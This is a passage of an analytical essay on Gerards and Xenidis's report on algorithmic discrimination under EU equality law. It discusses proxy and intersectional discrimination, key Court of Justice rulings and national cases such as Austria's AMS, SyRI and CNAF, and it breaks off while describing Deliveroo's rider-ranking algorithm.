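# Janneke Gerards and Raphaële Xenidis on algorithmic discrimination and EU equality law

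## What is the report, and how does it say discrimination enters algorithms?

*Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (2021), by Janneke Gerards and Raphaële Xenidis, is a legal study of software that disadvantages women, ethnic minorities or other groups when it ranks, scores or selects people. EU lawmakers wrote their bans on discrimination with human beings in mind, such as an employer who will not hire women or a landlord who turns away Roma tenants. Gerards and Xenidis ask whether the same bans can deal with algorithms, which are sets of computer instructions that turn input data into an output such as a score or a decision. They conclude that the law offers real protection but has serious gaps. Equality lawyers had complained about most of these gaps for years, and the spread of algorithms makes them matter more.

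Gerards is a professor of fundamental rights law at Utrecht University, and Xenidis held posts at Edinburgh and Copenhagen when they wrote the report. The European Commission commissioned it through its network of legal experts in gender equality and non-discrimination, but the views are Gerards and Xenidis's own. They finished drafting in October 2020. The report came out on 10 March 2021, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Dr Raphaële Xenidis co-authors report on Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (2021), about six weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

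Gerards and Xenidis based their legal analysis on legislation, case law and scholarship, often reasoning by analogy because few courts had yet ruled on algorithms. They also sent 11 sets of questions about the situation in their country to legal experts in 31 countries: the EU's 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and the United Kingdom.

### Why "discrimination" and not "bias"

A *protected ground* is a characteristic on which EU law forbids discrimination. The six grounds are sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. An employer who rejects an applicant for being 58 has acted on a protected ground, unlike one who rejects him for the football club he supports.

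*Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground, as when a garage owner refuses to hire a mechanic because she is a woman. The law allows only a short list of exceptions. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, a security firm that hires only people over 1.75 metres tall will reject nearly all women and a much smaller share of men. The rule is unlawful unless the firm can show an *objective justification*, meaning a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means. The victim does not have to prove intent in either case, which matters a good deal when software produces the decision.

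Computer scientists more often speak of "bias", which broadly means systematic error of any kind and, in debates about fairness, usually means error that favours privileged groups. Gerards and Xenidis avoid the word because it is too wide for their purpose. An algorithm that disadvantages people on low incomes may well be biased, and many would call it wrong, but poverty is not one of the six grounds that EU equality law protects. The law can help those people only if they are also disproportionately women, for example, or members of an ethnic minority.

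A model can also raise a discrimination problem without any statistical error. If a bank's model predicts defaults perfectly but rejects far more applicants of one ethnic origin, the bank will still have to justify using it.

The term "unfairness" has a different problem, because fairness has too many definitions. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes four popular ones. One requires a system to give different groups the same predictions on average. Another requires it to approve the same share of deserving people in each group, such as borrowers who do repay. EU equality law mostly prohibits discrimination and prescribes neither definition. It permits positive action in favour of a disadvantaged group but does not require states to take any.

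### A hiring system, from planning to use

Gerards and Xenidis distinguish two broad types of algorithm. In a *rule-based* algorithm, people write every step as an "if this, then that" rule, such as "if a car exceeds 100 km/h, then its driver pays a €150 fine". The output is predictable because programmers have fixed all the rules in advance. In *machine learning*, developers supply examples and a goal, and the computer works out a formula that fits the examples. Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answer, such as emails that people have marked as spam. Unsupervised learning uses examples without labels, so the computer can only look for groupings and patterns. In reinforcement learning, a third form of machine learning, the system tries out actions and receives positive or negative feedback depending on whether it achieves a set aim.

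Human choices can introduce discrimination into both families of algorithms. Gerards and Xenidis follow these choices through three stages, which they take from a 2020 Dutch study by Kulk, Van Deursen and others. Suppose a supermarket chain wants software to sort applications for store manager. The chain is invented, but its decisions are of the kinds that Gerards and Xenidis list.

In the *planning* stage, the chain decides what the software is for, whether to build or buy it, what data to use and what recruiters will do with the output. The board wants managers who rise fast, and it decides to use ten years of personnel files, in which most of the managers are men. Both decisions favour men before anyone has written any code. Buying a finished product would not remove the problem, because the chain would inherit someone else's choices, perhaps made with data from another country.

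In the *development* stage, data scientists have to turn "rises fast" into something a computer can measure, and they choose "promoted within three years". A woman who spent one of those years on maternity leave now counts as a weaker example of a manager. The data scientists also decide which facts about each applicant to include, and they add old appraisal scores, which reflect the appraisers' opinions. Then they train and test the model. If they check only its overall accuracy, they will not find out that it is wrong more often about women.

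The *use* stage involves new people. Someone decides that the top 50 applicants get an interview, and recruiters decide whether to look at the 51st. Someone also has to monitor the results, and if that person never compares the success rates of men and women, discrimination can go unnoticed for years.

### The six challenges

Gerards and Xenidis sort the risks into six "challenges". Discrimination enters a system through stereotypes, data and proxies, while opacity, scale and divided responsibility make it hard to notice and correct.

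**Human stereotypes and cognitive bias.** Programmers can build their assumptions into the rules. Gerards and Xenidis cite a fitness studio whose software controlled access to the changing rooms. It locked a Dr Selby out of the women's room because it classed her as a man based on the title "Dr". Other errors come from the people who read the output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement. Recruiters may also accept a score because they would feel obliged to explain overruling it. With *anchoring*, a judge who sees a suggested sentence for shoplifting will tend to stay near it, even if she would have chosen a very different one alone. Both effects make human control over the final decision less of a safeguard than people often assume.

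**Data.** Some data are wrong, like the reading from a faulty speed sensor. Some leave people out. Facial recognition software, for example, has performed worst on Black women because its developers trained it on too few of their faces. Data that accurately record an unequal past are the hardest case. If the supermarket chain promoted mostly men, a model trained on its files will rank men higher. A feedback loop can then set in. The chain hires the people the model ranks highly, so only they can be promoted. Their promotions go into the next round of training data, which then seems to confirm the previous round.

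Machine learning finds correlations, some of which may reflect only prejudice. Gerards and Xenidis give the example of sex correlating with performance ratings because assessors have consistently marked women lower for the same work. Deleting "sex" from the data does not solve the problem, because other details, from clicking behaviour to postcodes, remain as *proxies*, data points that correlate with the protected ground and can stand in for it.

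A little arithmetic shows why. Say that past assessors marked women down by 10 points. A model that has to predict those marks without access to anyone's sex will be most accurate if it calculates:

predicted mark = expected quality of work − 10 × P(woman | rest of the file)

where the last term is the probability that the applicant is a woman, given everything else in the file. An applicant whose school, hobbies and career breaks make that probability 90% loses 9 points. One at 20% loses 2. The penalty has not gone away. It now falls on everyone whose file resembles a woman's, including some men. No single detail has to be a strong clue, since many weak ones together will do. Deletion also has a cost, because without a record of who is a woman the chain can no longer easily check how women fare. And an employer acting in bad faith can choose a proxy on purpose, which lawyers call *masking*.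 How courts classify proxies is a separate difficulty.

Kusner and Loftus make a related point about courts that use algorithms in parole decisions. Developers can remove ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number may also reflect biased policing. Developers then have to choose between removing nearly all the data and keeping data they know to be biased.

Algorithms are often opaque. A rejected applicant rarely learns how the software scored her, and might not understand the formula if she did. Trade secrets can prevent even experts from examining it. Gerards and Xenidis acknowledge that other scholars, including Kleinberg and colleagues, have more faith in the transparency of algorithms and think it could help fight discrimination.

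A flawed hiring model can do harm faster and on a larger scale than a prejudiced recruiter, because it assesses applicants in seconds at every company that uses it.

Responsibility can be hard to assign because one firm may collect the data, another train the model, a third sell it and a fourth use it. Some systems also take their input from other systems. A victim who can show that the outcome was discriminatory may still not know whom to sue.

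### Two studies from 2019

Much of the evidence Gerards and Xenidis cite comes from the United States. Two American studies are stronger evidence than the press stories in the report, because the researchers measured the effects and could say something about the cause.

Most research on discriminatory advertising before *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) looked at *targeting*, the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. That paper looked at *delivery*, the platform's choice of which of those people actually see it. Facebook auctioned each available ad slot, and the winner depended on the bid and on how likely Facebook thought users were to respond. The team spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, and within each experiment varied one feature at a time while keeping the target audience the same.

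Facebook reported the sex of the people reached but not their race, so the researchers inferred the racial split from Facebook's figures by location. To make this possible, they used North Carolina voter records to build audiences in which all the white voters lived in one set of media markets and all the Black voters lived in another.

In the most skewed cases, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, ads for lumber jobs reached one that was 90% male and 72% white, and ads for jobs with taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Budget also affected who saw an ad. The same ad reached an audience that was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one.

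In one experiment, the team made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the stereotypically male and female pictures to different audiences. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so the difference must have come from automated image classification.

Ali and colleagues say they can speak only for their own ads, not for job advertising in general. About a tenth of the deliveries in the race experiments fell outside the chosen areas, and the ads aimed for clicks, a goal that an advertiser can change. The data also date from 2019 or earlier. Still, the results establish that an employer can choose a neutral audience and get a segregated one. Facebook had by then agreed, in a legal settlement, to stop advertisers from targeting job ads by age or gender, but that measure does not change how Facebook delivers the ads.

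The second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and outputs, as well as data on what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers seldom get. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

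The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. They then simulated a fair version by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

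Of the three stages, the decisive mistake came in defining the goal, when the developers chose what to predict. They wanted to find patients with great health needs and used the cost of care as a proxy. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness. Cost was a proxy in a different sense from the one above, because it stood in for illness, not race. Deleting suspicious inputs would not have helped, because even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked Black patients too low.

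Researchers have since used the case to test tools that look for this kind of error. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, they took a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data they had, and labelled it separately by total cost, avoidable cost and number of active chronic conditions. They report that their method, AEquity, could identify the least biased of the three labels from a sample that small. The study tested the method on stored data and does not show whether hospitals' current systems have the same fault.

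### Where the technical account goes wrong

Gerards and Xenidis are lawyers. They took much of their technical chapter from legal scholarship and from the Dutch study, which one of them had contributed to. Most of the chapter is sound, but three claims are not, and one of them affects the legal argument.

Gerards and Xenidis write that in unsupervised learning people can check only the output, and that this is why such algorithms are often called "black boxes". But opacity has little to do with whether the training examples were labelled. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers is hard to interpret with or without labels, while a simple grouping of shoppers by age and spending is easy to interpret without them. Algorithms can also be opaque because they are kept secret, which is what Ali and colleagues mean by "black box". The mistake has little effect on the legal analysis,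 because when Gerards and Xenidis discuss proof, they correctly attribute opacity to machine learning in general and to trade secrets. It would mislead only a reader who concluded that a supervised hiring tool must be easy to inspect.

Gerards and Xenidis also write that *deep learning*, which uses many-layered neural networks, can find patterns without extensive training on selected data and without human feedback. In practice it usually needs more data than simpler methods, and people usually select those data. In the report's own example of facial recognition, the fault lay in the choice of training faces. This matters for responsibility because if systems really taught themselves, there might be nobody to blame for the data. But somebody chose the data, as Gerards and Xenidis acknowledge when they discuss the human factor.

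The most important claim, that machine-learning systems keep changing while in use, is true of only some systems. In a preview of the report under the same title, Gerards and Xenidis wrote that these algorithms "autonomously evolve", and in the report they describe them as "in constant evolution". Some do change continually, including many that set prices or choose ads. But many others stay fixed after training and change only when the developer trains and releases a new version. Gerards and Xenidis partly recognise this when they warn that supervised systems go out of date and need regular updating and revalidation. There would be little need for this warning if the systems updated themselves.

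Gerards and Xenidis base several of their legal conclusions on the stronger claim. They argue that direct discrimination is a poor fit partly because an algorithm's categories shift, so nobody can say whether a category matches a protected ground at a given moment. They also cite this shifting to question whether EU law should protect some grounds so much more widely than others. And they fear that evidence may vanish once an algorithm has "mutated".

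All of this is much weaker for a fixed model. The version that rejected an applicant is a file that its owner can keep. An expert with access to it could run thousands of old applications through it and compare the results for men and women, which nobody can do with a human recruiter's past state of mind. Getting access is still a serious obstacle, as is the possibility that the company has deleted the old version, but legislators can deal with both through ordinary rules on disclosure and record-keeping.

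The arguments about proxies, biased data and gaps in the law's coverage still hold after the correction, because a model that never changes can use a postcode as a proxy for ethnicity just as well as one that keeps changing.

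## Can EU equality law deal with proxy and intersectional discrimination?

A model that uses a postcode as a proxy for ethnicity breaks EU equality law only if that law covers what the model is used for. EU equality law includes a series of directives, which are laws that every member state has to put into its own legislation. Coverage is patchy because each directive has its own list of protected grounds and its own *material scope*, meaning the areas of life in which it applies.

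| Ground | Employment | Goods and services | Education | Media and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | No | Not their content |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | No |

The table shows only the minimum, and member states can go further. It includes the word "probably" because the directive on race does not mention media or advertising. Gerards and Xenidis think it logical to assume that the directive covers them, but would welcome certainty.

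The bottom row matters most when companies profile consumers. Gerards and Xenidis expect algorithmic discrimination to be most common in the market for goods and services, where companies track people's behaviour and adjust offers and prices in response. If a travel insurer's model infers that a customer is gay and quotes a higher premium, the insurer breaks no EU equality directive, though national law may be stricter.

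Gerards and Xenidis also worry that EU law on sex and race discrimination may not cover prices calculated for one person, because the directives apply only to goods and services "available to the public". This doubt seems slight, since insurance premiums have always varied from customer to customer, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied sex equality law to them in *Test-Achats* (2011).

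Gerards and Xenidis make a more useful argument about advertising. The directive on sex equality in goods and services excludes the "content" of advertising, but they point out that it does not mention distribution. A picture of a housewife in a detergent advertisement is content, whereas a platform's showing an advertisement for a flat mostly to men is distribution, which can keep women from getting the flat. They admit that no case law supports this reading.

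Job advertisements are easier to deal with, because the rules on access to employment cover them for all six grounds. In *Feryn* (2008) and later cases, the Court held that an employer can discriminate by deterring people from applying, even when it is not recruiting. By analogy, the skewed job advertisements that Ali and colleagues ran on Facebook could be unlawful in Europe. The analogy is imperfect because a woman who never sees an advertisement has not been deterred by it, but the effect on who applies is much the same.

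Even in employment, protection is incomplete. Gerards and Xenidis cite a study by Barzilay and Ben-David in which women on a work platform earned about two thirds of men's hourly pay. An algorithm that rewards constant availability could widen such a pay gap, because women on average do more of the caring at home. But the right to equal pay belongs to workers, and platforms often treat people who work through them as self-employed. The Court disregards that label when someone is self-employed only on paper. People who really are self-employed have some protection against discrimination but no right to equal pay.

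### Is refusing a postcode direct discrimination?

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 200 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. Its model rejects everyone from one postcode and accepts everyone else.

| | Refused | Accepted | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (200) | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everyone else (800) | 20 | 780 | 2.5% |

Minority applicants are 36 times as likely to be refused. The bank can try to show an objective justification if this is indirect discrimination, but it has almost no defence if the discrimination is direct.

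The Court has sometimes treated a proxy as the protected ground. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre turned down a woman because she was pregnant, and the Court held that this was direct sex discrimination. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), it declined to do the same for country of birth. A Danish credit company had asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina for extra proof of identity. According to training slides from ERA, an academy for European lawyers, the company did this with people born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court reasoned that nobody can presume each country has only one ethnic group. It found neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

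Gerards and Xenidis read these cases as requiring a proxy to overlap almost completely with the protected ground. They ask whether an overlap of 90% or 80% might be enough, and leave the question open.

Part of the difficulty is that "overlap" can mean either the share of the people affected who belong to the group or the share of the group that is affected. In the bank example both happen to be 90%. In *Dekker* they differed widely. Everyone whom an employer rejects for being pregnant is, in the Court's reasoning, a woman, but most women who apply for jobs are not pregnant. So Gerards and Xenidis are wrong to say that the proxy covers almost exactly the same people as the ground. The Court relied instead on the fact that the criterion could hurt only women. The bank's postcode criterion fails that test, because 20 of the people the bank refuses are not from the minority.

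A second route to direct discrimination, however, does not depend on a percentage. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six to seven metres up on pylons in mostly Roma districts, but below two metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper who could not read her meter complained.

Gerards and Xenidis read *CHEZ* too narrowly when they present it as a case about indirect discrimination. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with direct discrimination first. It held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents, even if other people lived there too. The Court left the decision to the Bulgarian court but listed facts that pointed towards direct discrimination. The company placed meters high up only in Roma districts,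 had said in other cases that Roma people did most of the tampering, and offered no evidence because it considered the problem "common knowledge". The Court addressed indirect discrimination only in case the Bulgarian court found no direct discrimination.

Under *CHEZ*, the bank's managers discriminated directly if they chose the postcode to keep the minority out, whether the overlap was 90% or 60%. Gerards and Xenidis rightly say that the law on indirect discrimination covers this kind of masking, but *CHEZ* gives the victim a stronger claim. If instead a model picked the postcode because past borrowers there had defaulted, and nobody at the bank thought about ethnicity, it is much harder to find a "reason" of the kind the Court had in mind, so indirect discrimination is the safer claim.

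The Court returned to the subject on 18 December 2025, in a case about Danish public housing that it summarised in *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025). Danish law requires a cut in the share of public family housing in certain poor neighbourhoods. One criterion for choosing them is that "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen whose leases were ending argued that this was ethnic discrimination.

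The Court repeated that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. But it added that a criterion can be directly linked to ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups, and that documents from the law's drafting can help prove the link. It also held that a higher risk of losing one's home can itself be less favourable treatment. On indirect discrimination, it said the disadvantage need not fall on a single ethnic group, which makes *Jyske Finans* less of an obstacle. The operative wording, in *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025) from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), refers to the treatment of "all the inhabitants", so tenants of Danish origin can benefit too.

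The ruling partly closes the gap for proxies. A company could no longer defend a "non-Western" variable in a risk model just by pointing out that it covers many ethnicities. And if a higher risk of eviction is less favourable treatment, a lower credit score might be as well. But the Court again left the decision to the national court, although its Advocate General, who advises the judges, had found direct discrimination. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026) called the part on ethnic origin "a step forward but not quite there yet". Algorithms pose a further problem, because a variable that a model selected by itself may have no equivalent of the drafting papers that show a parliament's reasoning.

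### How much the label matters

Gerards and Xenidis think the concept of indirect discrimination suits algorithms better than that of direct discrimination. A claimant can point to the effects, here 90% against 2.5%, without showing how the model works internally. It also does not matter whether the model contains the protected ground. They worry about the defence, because any legitimate aim can support it and courts judge necessity case by case.

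Suppose 3% of the bank's loans default when the model uses the postcode, and 3.3% when it does not. The directives do not specify how much accuracy a company must give up, so it is unclear whether using the postcode is "necessary". Gerards and Xenidis fear that if most algorithmic cases are treated as indirect discrimination by default, nobody will know in advance what is lawful, and protection will weaken.

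*CHEZ* suggests that the defence is narrower than Gerards and Xenidis imply, at least for ethnic origin, where the Court of Justice said that judges must interpret justification strictly. The electricity company had to prove that meter tampering was real and still a serious risk some 25 years on. It also had to show that no less harmful method would work, and the Court noted evidence that other electricity companies had moved their meters back down. Even without an alternative, the harm could be out of proportion to the aim, partly because most residents had never tampered with anything. This last point applies well to predictive models, since most people in a "high-risk" postcode usually repay their loans. However, a bank could present years of repayment data, while the electricity company had presented no figures.

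Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, reject the focus on indirect discrimination as undesirable and legally flawed. They argue that certain forms of bias in widely used algorithms might be direct discrimination. The three returned to the question with a computer scientist in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), which gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups of drivers. The company can answer a claim of indirect discrimination by arguing that it has no other way to keep passengers safe, but that argument would generally not help it against a claim of direct discrimination.

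Weerts and colleagues propose a test with two requirements. *Proxy capacity* means that the model contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, inextricably linked to a protected ground. *Proxy use* means that the model applies it in a way that leaves someone worse off. For instance, a photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, but a model that analyses photographs does not necessarily use that information against anyone. Weerts and colleagues offer the test only for the clearest cases, and they describe the Court's own approach to such links as intuitive and sometimes inconsistent.

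The supermarket chain from the earlier example shows how direct and indirect discrimination might be distinguished. If its hiring model deducts points for months of maternity leave, the reasoning in *Dekker* applies and the discrimination is direct. If it deducts points for months of absence, men who were ill lose points too, and the claim is more likely to be for indirect discrimination.

The model that learned to copy prejudiced appraisals is harder to classify, because none of its inputs is exclusive to women. Weerts and colleagues discuss a useful distinction by the American scholars Prince and Schwarcz. An insurer's model might use part-time work to predict accidents because part-time workers are more often women, who drive more safely. A hiring model might use vocabulary because it reflects education, which also correlates with religion. The insurer's model gets its predictive power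 from the protected ground, as the appraisal model does, but the hiring model does not. There is a good argument for calling the use of such inputs direct discrimination when their predictive power comes from the protected ground, but none of the rulings above involved a combination of inputs that each correlate only weakly with that ground.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Gerards and Xenidis accept that direct discrimination applies if a protected ground plays a role in the treatment, and Adams-Prassl and colleagues accept that indirect discrimination has an important place. Under the current case law, Gerards and Xenidis have the stronger argument about a postcode that a model picked up from repayment data. However, they concede too much on deliberate proxies and on criteria that can hurt only one group.

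### Association and wrong guesses

The bank also refused 20 people who do not belong to the minority. The shopkeeper in *CHEZ* was not Roma either, but the Court held that she could still rely on the ban because she suffered the disadvantage together with her Roma neighbours. Lawyers call this *discrimination by association*. The concept goes back to *Coleman* (2008), in which an employer treated a woman badly because she cared for her disabled child. The Court held that this was direct discrimination on the ground of disability, although she had no disability herself.

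Gerards and Xenidis apply *Coleman* to online profiling. A woman might look up wheelchair-accessible restaurants because her partner uses a wheelchair, and lose an opportunity because a profiling system classes her as disabled. *Coleman* should protect her, but only if the opportunity was a job. If it was a cheap insurance offer, EU law would not protect her, or even a customer who was disabled.

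Now suppose that she has no disabled partner and was only writing a travel guide, so the system has guessed wrong. The European Commission thinks the directives also cover wrong assumptions. Gerards and Xenidis doubt that the Court agrees, because of *Kaltoft* (2014), in which a Danish local authority dismissed an obese childminder. The Court told the national court to determine whether his obesity was a disability, rather than whether his employer had seen it as one. This is weak evidence against the Commission's view, since the Danish court had asked whether obesity can be a disability and not whether a mistaken belief is enough. In *Coleman* and *CHEZ*, the Court explained that the ban applies to the ground of discrimination and not to a category of person. That reasoning would naturally cover the travel writer, though no ruling discussed here settles the point.

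A later ruling has strengthened the law on discrimination by association. In *G.L. v AB SpA* (2025), also known as *Bervidi*, a woman who worked as an underground station operator in Italy asked for permanent fixed hours to care for her disabled son. Her employer gave her only temporary arrangements and later dismissed her. The Court held that the ban on *indirect* disability discrimination also protects employees who care for a disabled child. Employers must make reasonable adjustments for these employees unless the burden is disproportionate.

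The ruling in *Bervidi*, which did not involve algorithms, would matter for software that assigns shifts. A program that gives the best hours to whoever is always available disadvantages parents like G.L., even if it contains no data on disability, and those parents can now challenge it. The ruling helps less when a system links people to a group only through their clicks, because the Court relied on the care that the parent provides.

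### Combinations of grounds

*Intersectional discrimination* is disadvantage that comes from a combination of grounds and does not appear when a court examines each ground separately. The Court dealt with it badly in *Parris* (2016). David Parris worked at Trinity College Dublin, whose pension scheme would pay his surviving partner a pension only if the two had married or entered a civil partnership before he turned 60. He was already over 60 when Ireland introduced civil partnerships for same-sex couples, so he could never have met the condition in Ireland.

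The Court found no unlawful discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation or age. It accepted that discrimination can involve several grounds, but held that combining them creates no new category of discrimination if the claimant cannot establish discrimination on any of the grounds "taken in isolation". That left Parris without a remedy, because his disadvantage came from being both gay and over 60. A younger gay colleague could have registered in time, and a straight colleague of his own age could have married decades earlier.

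An invented hiring model shows how much this approach can miss. It assesses four groups of 100 applicants each and selects these shares:

| | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Women | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A court that compares men with women finds a rate of 50% for each group, and it finds the same when it compares the majority with the minority. Yet a minority woman has less than half the chance that a minority man or a majority woman has. An auditor who checked one ground at a time would miss this disparity and pass the model.

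A court could find the problem without creating a new category by comparing minority women with minority men. The 40-percentage-point gap would then look like sex discrimination. Gerards and Xenidis see some room for a more flexible approach, because in *Odar* (2012) and *Bedi* (2018) the Court took account of how grounds combined without using the term "intersectional".

They expect algorithms to make such cases more common, since a model can respond to a profile that only a few people share. Discrimination against such small groups is also harder to detect statistically. Dividing each of the six grounds into just two categories gives 64 combinations. With 1,000 applicants, each combination would have about 16 people on average, often too few to tell discrimination from chance.

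### Groups that no ground covers

The directives contain a closed list of six grounds. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU treaties, bans discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names. Its examples include social origin, genetic features, language, property and birth. The Charter therefore seems able to protect people whom the directives leave out.

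So far the Court has not used Article 21 of the Charter to add grounds to the list. In *Kaltoft* it refused to add obesity, and held that an obese worker is protected only if the obesity amounts to a disability. Gerards and Xenidis would like a broader reading of Article 21. In both 2025 rulings the Court used the Charter only to interpret disability and ethnic origin, which were already on the list. That helps people whose situation is close to a listed ground, but not others. Even the scope of the listed grounds is uncertain. The Court has treated discrimination over gender reassignment as sex discrimination since 1996, but Gerards and Xenidis find it uncertain whether intersex and non-binary people, whom software may force into "male" or "female", are protected too.

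Algorithms can also create groups that nobody had thought of as groups. Gerards and Xenidis mention dog owners, whom a system might single out because dog ownership correlates with openness to certain kinds of advertising. They ask whether lawmakers should add new protected grounds or make the list open-ended.

*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives a more serious example. An electricity company finds that 5% of customers who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 disappear owing €1,000. It demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in that group and €100 from other customers. The average loss in the group is only €50 per customer, but the 95% who don't disappear must also pay €1,000 up front because of what others did. In a real example of the same kind, some Dutch car insurers charged people more if their house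 number included a letter, such as 4A.

The example assumes that the group matches the whole population in ethnicity, sex and age. It cannot match in age, because everyone in it was born within the same seven-year period. But EU equality law does not cover age discrimination in electricity contracts, so the customers would have no claim under it anyway.

Being disadvantaged by a prediction is a weak reason for protection under equality law. Dog owners, for example, have no history of exclusion from jobs or housing, and they are not treated the same way everywhere. If every statistical category counted as a ground, companies would have to justify nearly every distinction they made, and courts would have less attention for the groups the law was meant to protect. The argument for protection would be stronger if many companies bought the same model and therefore excluded the same people everywhere.

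Poverty is a better candidate for a new ground. The same article describes an American online shop that charged less in big cities, where customers had other shops nearby, so richer people paid lower prices on average. Poor people face this kind of disadvantage repeatedly and often cannot escape it by changing their behaviour. Article 21 already mentions property and social origin, but the directives that people can use against an employer or a shop mention neither.

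## What did the survey of 31 countries find, and can victims prove their case?

Even where a directive applies, a victim has to show that discrimination took place. Gerards and Xenidis asked their national experts which algorithms companies and public authorities were using, what problems people had noticed and whether anyone had gone to court.

The survey answers record what legal experts in 31 countries knew or could find out in 2020, often from press reports and studies by campaign groups, so they cannot show how common algorithmic discrimination was. Gerards and Xenidis call their examples neither exhaustive nor representative, and a country with few examples may have had few people looking for them. Some of the evidence is weak. For instance, British councils used software to choose which housing benefit claims to check most closely, and in one small sample everyone it rated "high risk"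 was a working woman, which Gerards and Xenidis acknowledge could have been a coincidence.

### Five systems and what became of them

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed an algorithm to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups. The AMS planned to spend far more on individual counselling and training for the top two groups than for the lowest. The algorithm took account of sex, age, citizenship, health problems and caring responsibilities.

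The developers published one version of the formula in 2018. It adds up points for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability:

chance of finding work = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A man with a score of 0.10 has a 52% chance. An otherwise identical woman loses 0.14 points for her sex and another 0.15 if she has caring responsibilities. With both deductions, her chance falls to 45%. Men lose no points for caring. The AMS told Austria's equality ombud that caring affected women's chances but not men's, and did not say how it would correct for this. The forecast may well have been accurate, but if employers avoid hiring mothers, an accurate forecast can put some mothers in the group that gets the least help.

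The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020 because the profiling lacked a legal basis and job seekers had too few ways to contest the result. A federal court lifted the ban that December. Three years later, Austria's highest administrative court overturned that judgment and told the lower court to examine how strongly the score determines counsellors' decisions.

The Dutch system SyRI searched government data about the residents of selected areas for patterns that might indicate benefit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk models secret, so nobody could check whether they discriminated against people in poor neighbourhoods, and the court found this unacceptable. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

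Because this was a human rights case, the government had to justify its intrusion into people's private lives, and its secrecy counted against it. In an ordinary discrimination case, the claimants would first have had to produce evidence of discrimination, which the same secrecy would have made harder.

In France, a 2012 circular from the family benefits agency, CNAF, recommended targeting people born outside the EU for fraud checks. After the *Jyske Finans* ruling on country of birth, even this explicit recommendation was hard to challenge as ethnic discrimination under EU law. The 2025 ruling on Danish housing would make a challenge easier.

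CNAF's current practice is before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the agency calculates more than 13 million suspicion scores a month, and a low income, unemployment or a disability benefit raises the score. This is one side's account, as La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, is one of 25 organisations asking for a ban. But France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also told the court that the algorithm discriminates.

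EU equality directives do not cover discrimination based on income, or disability discrimination in state benefits. This may be why the brief filed by La Quadrature du Net (2026) and other claimants starts with data protection law and turns to discrimination later. The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026.

Gerards and Xenidis mistakenly write that the Conseil d'État annulled Parcoursup, the French university admissions system, because its objectives were unclear. The ruling they cite, from December 2017, annulled an April 2017 ministerial circular about the previous system, Admission Post-Bac, which drew lots when a course had too many applicants. Parcoursup opened in 2018 and is still in use.

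The criticism of secrecy does apply to Parcoursup. The state published the national code, but universities did not publish the local algorithms many of them used to rank applicants. An applicant could therefore study the national procedure and still not know why a university had ranked her 900th. In April 2020 France's Constitutional Council ruled that each university must publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it relied on algorithms.

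The private-sector case with the clearest outcome comes from Italy, where trade unions sued over "Frank", the algorithm the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. Riders with the best scores could start booking shifts at 11 a.m. on Mondays, and the others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m. Riders who booked a shift and did not log in lost points, whatever their reason.

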